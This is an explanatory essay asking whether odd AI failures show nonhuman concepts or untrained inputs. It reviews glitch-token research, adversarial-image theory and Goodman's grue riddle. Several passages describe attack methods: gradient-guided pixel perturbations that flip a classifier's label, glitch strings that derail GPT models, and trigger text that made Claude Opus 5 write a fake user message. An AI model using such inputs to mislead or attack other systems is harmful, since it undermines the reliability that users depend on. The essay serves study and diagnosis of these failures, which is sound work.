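# Do strange AI failures show nonhuman thinking or only unfamiliar inputs?

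## The two explanations and how they could be told apart

AI systems that do well on ordinary inputs sometimes fail on others in ways that no person would. Some language models return an unrelated word when a user asks them to repeat a certain string from their own vocabulary. An image classifier that recognises a panda in a photograph labels the photograph "gibbon" after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to see. KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human professional, can lose a huge group of stones that an amateur would save.

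There are two competing explanations of such failures. According to the nonhuman-concepts reading, a strange failure comes from categories or methods that differ from human ones and that the system also uses on ordinary inputs. If so, the classifier never sorted pandas the way people do, even when it labeled them correctly, and the altered photograph only revealed the difference. According to the unfamiliar-input reading, the failure comes from an input on which training placed little or no constraint, so it is poor evidence about how the system processes ordinary inputs. In that case, the classifier had to give the altered photograph some label, but nothing in its training had determined which.

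People easily confuse the two explanations. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, quotes the researchers who made the panda image, which their network classified as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They feared that such networks are "a Potemkin village" that works on natural data but proves fake at points of low probability. A Potemkin village is a row of false fronts, so the phrase suggests that the network never had anything like the concept of a panda. The remark about low probability suggests a milder explanation, that the network fails where it had nothing to learn from.

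The statistician Cosma Shalizi distinguished the two explanations in slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. People cannot tell the altered picture from the original but the network can, so perhaps it compares pictures using features very different from the ones humans use. Or perhaps the problem is the training set. Even ten million images leave big gaps around every image, and a procedure that scores answers only on those images does not constrain the network's answers in the gaps. In that case, he wrote, the network is doing exactly what its designers built it to do.

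Which explanation is right affects how far to trust the system's correct answers. If the nonhuman-concepts explanation is right about a case, the system has been reaching correct answers using something other than the concept people have in mind, and it may fail wherever the two would give different answers. If the unfamiliar-input explanation is right, the system's good record is still a reason to trust it on ordinary inputs, and the obvious remedy is to train it on a wider range of examples.

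### What makes a failure strange

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, tried to say what sets these failures apart from plain mistakes. A strange error, in their definition, meets two conditions. It results from a change to the input that people either do not notice or consider irrelevant to the task (subtlety), and the answer would strike people who knew the truth as radically wrong (radicality). This overlaps with the more familiar notion of an adversarial example, an input that someone builds or selects to make a system err. But an adversarial example may produce only a near miss, and a strange error may happen with nobody trying. Their instance of the accidental sort is ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that researchers picked out because classifiers get them badly wrong. (It sits a little awkwardly with a condition about changes to the input, since nobody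 changed anything.)

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the kind of error matters, not just the number. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which Roger sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. That mistake makes us less confident that he knew what a cube was in the other cases. They apply the point to an oncologist who is right 950 times in 1,000 and a medical AI that is right 990 times. They argue that the AI's higher accuracy does not settle which to believe, because we know roughly what kinds of mistakes doctors make but not what kinds the AI makes.

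One account of strange errors is a version of the nonhuman-concepts explanation. People treat "elephant" and "hippopotamus" as similar labels, but a trained model may arrange some labels so differently that "hippopotamus" lies next to "cube". The definition of a strange error does not establish this, because a system that arranged its labels as people do could still answer "hippopotamus" for an input unlike anything in its training. The model's ranking of labels for ordinary pictures would help tell the two explanations apart. If "hippopotamus" regularly comes second for unaltered photographs of cubes, the arrangement really is odd. If "box" comes second, and "hippopotamus" appears only after someone tampers with the picture, the account loses most of its support.

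The definition also fits images better than it fits the other cases. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a mistake can be radical when the only possible answers are yes and no. And in the Go example, every stone is visible and bears on the game.

### Training distribution and three kinds of unfamiliar input

A system's training distribution is the kinds of input it learned from and how often each occurred. An image classifier learns from photographs, and a language model learns from text. Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words, and the model receives each token as a single unit, not as letters. The model represents each token at its input by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A string can therefore be ordinary as a row of letters but almost absent from training as a token. A glitch token is a vocabulary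 entry that the model cannot handle normally, usually because it was so rare in training.

Learning theory gives a fairly exact sense to the idea that training constrains some answers and not others. Take a set of candidate rules with "VC dimension" *d*, a measure of its flexibility: the size of the largest collection of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A classic theorem from the 1980s gives the number of training examples *m* that suffices:

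*m* ≥ (*C* · *d* / ε) · log(1/(δε)), where *C* is a constant.

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate rule that fits all of them errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The guarantee has a condition, which Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put at the centre of their paper: the new inputs must come from the same distribution as the old ones. (They add that the theorem does not explain modern deep learning even there, because the networks are far too flexible for the number of examples.)

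They then relax the condition. Among all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of the test, ρ is the lowest ratio of a set's share of the training distribution to its share of the test. The theorem still holds if ερ replaces ε in the formula, so if some troublesome inputs are a hundred times rarer in training than in the test, the learner needs rather more than a hundred times as many examples. If inputs that never occur in training make up at least a share ε of the test, ρ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The unfamiliar-input reading describes this last situation.

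Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution", but the phrase covers too much. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines it for whole collections of data. Test data are out of distribution when combinations of inputs and labels have different probabilities than in training. The inputs may have changed while the right answer to each stays the same (covariate shift), or the relation between inputs and answers may have changed (semantic shift). In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) object that "different from the training data" is an ambiguous standard, so people may believe they have solved a general problem when their progress holds only in limited cases. For strange failures, it helps to separate three situations.

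An unfamiliar input here means a kind of input the system has never seen, since nearly every new photograph is one it has never seen. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier may label it a dog with high confidence if the picture contains some feature that separates dogs from cats. Because the classifier had no correct label to choose, its error is only weak evidence that it tells cats from dogs in an odd way.

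The input may also be of a familiar kind but have an unusual detail. Aaronson and colleagues imagine training photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then a new photograph in which it is yellow. The new photograph has a right answer, and a person sees no reason why the pixel should affect it.

Other inputs would never arise naturally. Shalizi describes images that researchers evolved by computer until a network labelled them as familiar objects with at least 99.6% certainty, though to people they looked like static or abstract patterns. The altered panda is harder to classify, because a person sees a familiar kind of picture with a negligible change, but that change came from a search that no camera performs. The structure of the change matters more than its size. In figures Shalizi reproduces for handwritten digits, a network was still 51% accurate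 under random noise with an average distortion of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while a distortion of 0.063 found by search reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why training leaves the rule open

In 1946 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman published an argument that shows why good behaviour on past cases cannot settle what a system will do on new ones. Let *t* be some future time. An object is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Suppose that before *t* a gemmologist fills a notebook with records of emeralds, all of them green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that for every entry that reads "this emerald is green", the statement "this emerald is grue" is also true. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first hypothesis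 predicts that the first emerald anyone examines after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that "green" can seem as contrived as "grue", which has a date hidden in its definition. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) and imagined people who grow up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words. To them "green" would seem contrived, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. He concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions. He called this entrenchment. In Buckner's retelling, W. V. Quine added an evolutionary reason, that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive.

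Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is as deep as Goodman thought. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, says that philosophers had long known that a past pattern can continue in many ways. He attacks only the further claim that, because the two vocabularies are symmetrical, no account of induction could ever choose between the continuations. The discussion of strange failures needs only the older, more modest point.

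It applies directly to the pixel example. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The developers want the rule "answer *x*". Another rule is "answer *x* if *y* = 0, and the opposite of *x* if *y* = 1". Since *y* was 0 in every training photograph, the two rules agree on all of them, and more photographs with red pixels would not distinguish them. Aaronson and colleagues note that a network could represent either rule about as easily. If the pixel is yellow, the second rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

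Something other than the data must therefore favour one rule, and researchers call this the learner's inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that deductive logic alone forces no relation between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in practice, a single training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave very differently in use. It found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction from health records, and genomics.

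Aaronson and colleagues propose a bias toward sparse rules, those that depend on few features of the input. "Answer *x*" uses one feature and its rival uses two, so the bias favors the sensible rule. They prove that if the training and test distributions match on every feature that either the learned rule or the true rule uses, the learned rule generalizes to the test distribution, however much the other features change. The match must include the learned rule's features because that rule may also depend on a feature that never varied in training.

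That caveat applies to both readings. If changing one feature and nothing else changes a system's answer, then the system's rule depends on that feature, whether or not anyone thinks it should. The two readings are therefore not strict opposites, since an unfamiliar input can reveal something about the rule that ordinary inputs concealed. But it can do so only if the system has a rule. If a network swapped cats and dogs on every photograph with a yellow pixel, the pattern would show which rule it had learned, whereas haphazard answers would show only that its training hadn't prepared it for those photographs. Even consistent swapping would be an awkward case for the nonhuman-concepts reading, because the network's dependence on the pixel never changed an answer in training and none of its ordinary successes relied on it.

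*The strangest error*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that a theory able to predict which strange errors a model will make would amount to a general principle of induction, so no such theory can exist if Goodman's riddle has no solution. This may well be right about prediction, but diagnosing a failure already found is a smaller task, because the investigator can vary the input, retrain the system and watch what changes.

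### Five questions to put to each case

The first question is *whether the cause of the failure also helps the system with ordinary inputs*. If the pattern that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon also helps it recognise real gibbons, that strongly supports the nonhuman-concepts reading. If the cause has no effect until the odd input arrives, as with the yellow pixel, that supports the unfamiliar-input reading. This is the most direct of the five questions, but a yes does not settle which explanation is right. Buckner points out that a useful pattern may be an artefact, a by-product of how the system processes its input, as a lens flare is of a camera. A system can rely on such a by-product without having any concept, human or otherwise, of the thing in the picture.

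One test is whether the failure follows a pattern and whether it transfers, meaning that an input made to fool one system also fools another. Haphazard errors that differ from one system to the next suggest gaps in training. Regular errors suggest a rule, and if separately trained systems make the same wrong choice, they may have found the same rule in the data. *Adversarial Examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about images, saying that different programs written in haste would be unlikely to contain the same bug. A reader replied that different people often do write the same bug in programming puzzles. The reply has some force, because systems that learned from similar data with similar methods may share their gaps as well as their concepts. Transfer is therefore stronger evidence of a shared rule when the systems have less in common.

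An investigator can also test *whether a little training on such inputs removes the failure*. If it does, and ordinary performance doesn't suffer, the training seems to have filled a gap. If removing the failure takes a much larger model or lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, the cause was probably part of how the system did its normal work. But it is hard to know what the training changed. Wei Dai, in a comment on the LessWrong essay, suspects that training image classifiers against adversarial examples only teaches them to give less weight to certain features and leaves the underlying problem in place. A fair test would need new inputs of the same general sort that the extra training did not include. A failure that persists is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that there are too many odd inputs to cover with examples.

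*Can the system handle the same content in a familiar form?* Suppose a language model fails to copy a string when it arrives as one rare token, but copies the same letters when they arrive as several common tokens. This favours the unfamiliar-input explanation, because the model can copy and the failure comes from how the string was encoded. If the model fails in every form, a missing or different concept becomes more likely. Psychologists draw a related distinction between performance, which is what someone does under given test conditions, and competence, which is what they can do when those conditions don't interfere. Even if the model succeeds with the familiar form, its failure with the other still needs explaining, because people would regard the two forms as the same thing and the system evidently processes them differently.

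The remaining question is whether people make the same mistakes on the same inputs under comparable limits, such as seeing an image only briefly. If they do, the failure is not a sign of a peculiarly nonhuman concept. If they don't, the nonhuman-concepts explanation gains support, but only to the extent that the comparison is fair. People usually have time to look again, and they have a lifetime of different experience, so an input that is unfamiliar to the machine may be familiar to them. *Adversarial Examples* explains that in the usual attack on an image classifier, the attacker uses the network's own parameters to calculate which slight change to each pixel will do the most damage. Nobody can run that calculation on a human brain, so a person who isn't fooled by a picture built to fool a network might still be fooled by one built to fool people.

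## Glitch tokens

Early in 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins accidentally discovered the best-known failures of language models on their own vocabulary, which they reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were working on a way to search for prompts that make a model give a chosen output. The method relied on tokens with related meanings having embeddings close together. To check this, they grouped the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. They kept finding the same few odd strings, which were unrelated to the clusters, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading space in the first two is part of the token). Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 token embeddings.

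Rumbelow and Watkins learned little from a web search, so they turned to ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception", and it gave the same wrong answers over many attempts. An older GPT-3 model was more erratic. Its replies included claims not to have heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults ("You're a jerk", in reply to "StreamerBot"). Some replies changed from one run to the next even at temperature zero, a setting at which a model should always pick its top-scoring token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors decided between them. If they were right, training had not favoured any one answer.

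They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated the vast majority without trouble, and after a second round with ChatGPT only 374 problem tokens remained. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". Most were fragments of words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", as a person might well do. The other 133 or so were truly weird, and made up roughly a quarter of one percent of the vocabulary.

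### How a vocabulary acquires tokens that a model never learns

Most language models get their vocabulary from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. Developers run it before they train the model, often on a smaller body of text than the model will train on. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. For example, "t" and "h" may become "th", and then "th" and "e" may become "the".

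A string can enter a tokenizer's vocabulary for trivial reasons. GPT-4 garbles " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL". Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that the token comes from a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several tokens of the coding model StarCoder2 to a single document that demonstrated very long variable names in Java. The merging algorithm also keeps every intermediate token, so " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary after it has become part of " TheNitromeFan", even if it almost never occurs without the "Fan".

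The developers then keep this vocabulary unchanged and train the model on other text, usually chosen more carefully. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that many of the strings they found seemed to come from Reddit threads, gaming logs and the back ends of online shops. These sources may have been in the text used to build the vocabulary but not in the text used to train the model.

In most models, training improves a token's input embedding only when that token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding stays near its small random starting value, or shrinks toward zero under weight decay, a routine training technique. The rest of the network never learns how to process it. When a user later types the string, the model has to respond using an embedding that carries almost no information about the string, including how it is spelled.

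### Comparing failures with training counts

In 2023 this explanation was still a conjecture. Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, tested it on about two dozen models. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo had to identify under-trained tokens from each model's weights. For most models they used the length of a token's input embedding, which should be close to zero if the token never appeared in the training data.

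That doesn't work for models that use the same table of embeddings both to take in tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Scoring adjusts every entry at every step. But it pushes all the tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction, and Land and Bartolo used this instead. They averaged the embeddings of some tokens that were certainly unused to get a reference vector *u*, and for every other embedding *e* they calculated the cosine distance:

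1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The result is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, so a small distance makes a token suspect.

"Fishing for Magikarp" took the most suspect 2% of each model's vocabulary and tested whether the model could be prompted to produce each token. One of the three prompts showed a device repeatedly echoing its input exactly, so that another repetition was the obvious continuation. The paper counted a token as a confirmed glitch token if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Every model tested had some, typically between 0.1% and 1% of its vocabulary.

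For one model, OLMo, they could compare all this with the number of times each token had occurred in training, because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI supplied the counts. The indicators followed the counts closely, among common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on 49,575 OLMo tokens, suspect or not. The model failed to produce 191 of them, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspect. That is a failure rate of 18% among the suspects and about 0.03% among the rest. (It also means that the model could produce most of the suspects, so a token can have had little training and still work.)

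Comparisons between models give even stronger evidence for the unfamiliar-input reading. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same dataset they trained it on, and only 1% of its suspect tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained on different text, and 18% failed. Likewise, " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from GPT-2's vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed it as a failure in GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed that vocabulary, but not in GPT-2. These models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the unfamiliar-input reading predicts the pattern, and it is hard to see why a nonhuman concept would appear or disappear depending on how well a model's training text matches the text used to build its vocabulary.

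### The same text in different tokens

If a model fails on glitch tokens only because it hasn't learned them, it should handle the same string when the string is split into tokens it has learned. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models. They asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it character by character, and count its characters, and they classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 of 128,256 tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B failed on 29,451 of 248,320 (11.86%).

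Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome". When a user writes "fort awesome" with a space, the model receives ordinary tokens and describes an icon library. Without the space, the string is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. When Tang and colleagues replaced that token with others that spell the same eleven letters, the model gave the relevant answer. So the model had the information about the library, but the single token didn't retrieve it. The model evidently connected the token with forts, so the token had probably received some training, but not enough.

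Their first attempt at a general repair was to delete the merge rules that produce the failing tokens. This repaired 37% of those tokens in the Llama model and 41% in the Qwen model, but it broke so many normal tokens that both models had more failures than before. For instance, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

GlitchPatch leaves the rules alone and swaps only the failing token. For each one, the program lists the ways of writing the same bytes with tokens that passed all three tasks, and ranks them by how reliable their parts were on some preliminary prompts. It tries the best eight. A candidate must pass three check tests, and then gets a score from twelve further prompts:

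*U* = (failures repaired / 12) − 2 · (successes broken / successes before) − 0.02 · (tokens added / 8)

Suppose the original token succeeded on three of the twelve prompts, and a replacement that adds two tokens repairs eight of the nine failures. Its score is 8/12 − 0.005, or about 0.66. If it also breaks one of the three successes, its score drops by 2/3, to just below zero. The program rejects any replacement that scores 0.05 or less. The highest-scoring replacement must then pass four more prompts, and Tang and colleagues tested the final result on prompts that the search had not used.

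The swap repaired an average of 85.10% of the failing tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. The share of the vocabulary that failed dropped from 14.88% to 2.27%. When the input contained a glitch token, accuracy on more practical tasks (answering questions about a named thing, copying a sentence and completing code) rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The models also got better at predicting the text after the glitch token, with loss falling by 3.8%, although the swap didn't change that text.

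This strongly supports the unfamiliar-input reading. Nobody changed anything inside the models, so the ability to handle these strings must already have been there. A rival method, GlitchEdit, also supports this reading. It changes only the failing token's embedding, by mixing in the embeddings of normal neighbours, and it repaired 58.39% of these tokens on average.

The result has limits, though, and the first is that most of these tokens are not glitch tokens in the 2023 sense.

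| Work | Model | What counted as a failure | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Both models failed to repeat it | 374 | 0.7% |
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% on every prompt | 556 | 0.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Failed to repeat it | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Failed to repeat, spell or count | 22,026 | 17.2% |

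Tang and colleagues do not report how often their failing tokens occurred in training, so they can only assume that most of them were unfamiliar. Some may have failed only because the model dropped a space at the start of the string, since the repetition task requires an exact match. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often do this even with normal tokens.

A model receives each token whole, so to count its characters it must have learned the number of letters from somewhere else. If a common token fails only at counting, the cause is the way the model takes in all text, which is closer to the nonhuman-concepts reading. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens, depending on the model, failed only this task. Tang and colleagues respond that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the trouble must lie mostly with particular tokens. Even so, this doesn't show that those tokens were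 rare.

The program also chose each replacement because it worked. When Tang and colleagues instead split every failing token by a fixed rule, such as into the pieces the tokenizer had built it from, they repaired only 32% to 54%. Even splitting tokens into single characters or bytes, with no limit on how many, repaired only about half. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation, under which any spelling made of well-learned tokens should work. A likely reason is that a word split into single letters is itself an unfamiliar sequence, even though each letter is familiar. So the 85% figure shows that *some* familiar form works for most of these strings, but not that their ordinary pieces do.

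Some tokens could not be repaired. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the failing tokens had no possible replacement because they were single bytes or other short units. Another 7.5% had at least one possible replacement, but the program found none that met the required score and passed the final test. Some of these unrepaired tokens could reflect a nonhuman concept, but others were left unrepaired because the required score was too strict. When Tang and colleagues lowered it to zero, the repair rate for this model rose from 87.50% to 90.23%.

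### Patterns in the wrong answers

A token with no training should produce haphazard wrong answers, but some of those from 2023 were not haphazard. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked the GPT-3 model to repeat " Dragonbound", it answered "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request. A token in Chinese characters, which Google translates as "dragon caller", also produced talk of gods. In reply to " petertodd", the model once spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. These replies are the best support for the nonhuman-concepts reading, because if a model reliably links a meaningless string with gods or madness, it may have categories that no person would recognise. Raemon and CronoDAS's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), an index page on LessWrong, lists later posts in which Watkins investigated " petertodd" further and explored the embedding spaces of GPT models.

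Such a claim needs controls. The run through the whole vocabulary showed that the model could repeat nearly every other token, so it was a good control for the failure but not for the themes. Rumbelow and Watkins collected their examples from repeated runs with several prompt wordings, and other replies to " petertodd" were nonsense, such as "N-U-T-M-A-N". To show that a theme belongs to a token, an investigator would have to run the same prompts with other unlearned tokens, with invented names, and with "Peter Todd" in ordinary tokens, and have someone sort the replies without knowing which prompt produced each one. The 2023 post reports no such comparison.

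Explorations of embedding space also need careful interpretation, because a model will produce a continuation for any list of numbers used as an embedding, even one that corresponds to no token. If a theme appears throughout the space, it is probably the model's default output for an unknown word. Only a theme confined to one region would suggest that the region represents a category.

The 2023 list of weird tokens includes " Skydragon", " Mechdragon", the Japanese name for Zeus, and "aterasu", which looks like the tail of Amaterasu, the Japanese sun goddess. A plainer explanation for the gods is that these tokens could easily have come from text about a single game. A model trained on a small amount of that text would have learned not much more than that dragons and gods go together. Something similar may be true of " petertodd". A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that GPT's training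 data included the website petertodd.org. These tokens were probably under-trained but not untrained, and a little training is enough to produce a pattern.

### A geometric conjecture

Another explanation of the "unspeakable" tokens needs no concepts at all, human or otherwise. To choose its next token, a model computes a vector *h* and scores each candidate by the dot product of *h* with that candidate's embedding. Suppose one token's embedding *e* lies inside the cloud formed by the others, in the exact sense that it is a weighted average of them:

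*e* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ᵢ = 1

Then its score is the same weighted average of the other scores:

*h* · *e* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*h* · *e*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ (*h* · *e*ᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. So for any *h*, some other token scores at least as high as this one, and at temperature zero the model can pick this one only if it ties for the highest score.

The conjecture fits Rumbelow and Watkins's finding that odd tokens lie near the centre of the cloud, which they said they could not explain well. But the distances they published were for GPT-J, which has one table for taking in tokens and another for scoring them, and a token near the centre of the first could be anywhere in the second. The argument is more promising for GPT-2, which uses one table for both.

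Training can also stop a model from producing a token without any such geometry, by lowering the token's score whenever it is not the right answer. Land and Bartolo found an extreme case in the model Jamba. It gave the marker that opens a text a probability of about one in a hundred million as output, even though the marker was plainly common in its training. A model's inability to produce a token is therefore poor evidence that the token is unfamiliar as input.

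The conjecture explains at most part of the failure. A model that cannot output " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token could still write it in several, and "distribute", the word produced instead, is not close to that string. GlitchPatch also repaired most failures by changing only the model's input.

### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in current commercial models, and cite one report each for GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Only the GPT-5 report clearly concerns a glitch token.

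*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) describes asking GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 instead returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", so it failed to copy the word but came close to translating it. The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning what it looks like. Finke had found the token by inspecting gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model's vocabulary extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

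Many of the odd tokens in that vocabulary are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate fifty of the Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 translated some correctly every time and others never, while Claude 4, the control, was always correct. The OpenAI models tended to do better on phrases that are more common on the code-hosting site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), as one would expect if limited exposure to a phrase gives a model limited competence with it. Surprisingly, the embeddings of these tokens were unusually long, whereas Land and Bartolo looked for short ones. One reader of Finke's article warned that many factors affect an embedding's length and that only further experiments could separate them.

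Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about a GPT-6 reply that repeated tokens endlessly. Under-trained tokens can cause this, as Land and Bartolo saw in OpenAI's older models, but the repetition alone does not show that an under-trained token was involved.

Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that the words "see the below", followed by a dash on its own line, could make Claude Opus 5 write what looked like another user's message. Hruss suggests that the model was completing an unfinished prompt, as a language model does before its developers train it to act as an assistant. One reader reproduced the effect about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than thirty tries on Claude's website but succeeded through the developer interface. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, tested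 a related trigger, a row of spaced hyphens, in 649 trials. Users had seen replies to this trigger that began with a colon, as if the model were finishing someone else's sentence.

None of that text is rare, so an unlearned token is an unlikely cause. The model seems to have used a familiar skill at the wrong moment, fluently continuing the user's side of the conversation. Here the strange output does come from a method the model uses on ordinary inputs, as the nonhuman-concepts reading requires, but that method is text prediction, not an alien category.

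The seahorse-emoji failure of 2025 resembles " SolidGoldMagikarp" even less. Users asked chatbots, in ordinary words, whether there is a seahorse emoji. Some chatbots said yes and then printed a fish, a horse or a string of other symbols. Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers share, has no seahorse. Glitch tokens cause trouble as inputs, but here the model handles the input well enough and fails because the emoji it would need to print does not exist. The false "yes" does not require a nonhuman concept, since Unicode has a dolphin, an octopus and a tropical fish, and a person might reasonably guess that it has a seahorse too. But after failing to find it on the keyboard, a person would stop instead of entering other symbols.

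## Adversarial images and the features behind them

The evidence on glitch tokens mostly points to a lack of training. That explanation is harder to apply to the altered panda, because it looks like an ordinary photograph to a person, and classifiers train on many ordinary photographs.

### A bounded change that alters the label

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the standard definition of an adversarial image. Let *x* be an image whose correct label is *y*, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that a network gives to class *c*. A perturbation δ turns *x* into an adversarial image if

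arg max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *x* + δ) ≠ *y*, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition means the network's top answer for the changed image is wrong. The second limits the size of the change. Researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm).

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common L∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each number change by up to eight of the 255 steps from darkest to brightest. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run several strong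 attacks and count the images the network still labels correctly, which gives an estimate that may be too high.

This definition uses the limit ε in place of human judgment, on the assumption that nobody would notice so small a change or think it mattered.

### The linear explanation

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who made the panda image, suggested in 2015 that small changes have large effects because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

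*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value by ε wherever the weight is negative and lowers it by ε wherever the weight is positive. Every one of these changes lowers the score, and the total drop is the number of values times ε times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of average size 0.05, that is

3,072 × 8/255 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8.

Each pixel value contributes less than 0.002. In a two-class classifier that converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a drop of 4.8, from 2.4 to −2.4, would lower the probability of "cat" from 92% to 8%.

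Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions are positive as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.05, the typical change is about √3,072 × 0.0016, or 0.09, which is 55 times smaller. This would explain why, in the handwritten-digit figures that Shalizi reproduced, a distortion found by search did far more damage than a larger random one.

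The calculation doesn't require an alien concept. The weights could form a recognisable picture of a cat's face, and the sum would come out the same. The attack works because there are many pixels and the attacker chooses all the changes to push the sum in the same direction, which doesn't happen in ordinary photographs. On this account, the classifier's rule may be sensible for photographs, and the wrong answer comes from an input on which nobody had checked it. That is close to the unfamiliar-input reading, although the classifier uses the same weights all the time.

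This account is incomplete, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that some adversarial examples depend on a network's nonlinear behavior, and that less linear networks are not more robust. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the best direction after each, work better than attacks that take one big step. If the network were close to linear over that distance, recalculating would help very little.

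### Why a good classifier might use fragile patterns

The linear account also does not explain why training gives a network those weights. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it does so because fragile patterns help to predict the label.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change the limit allows:

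E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but an attacker can reverse it.

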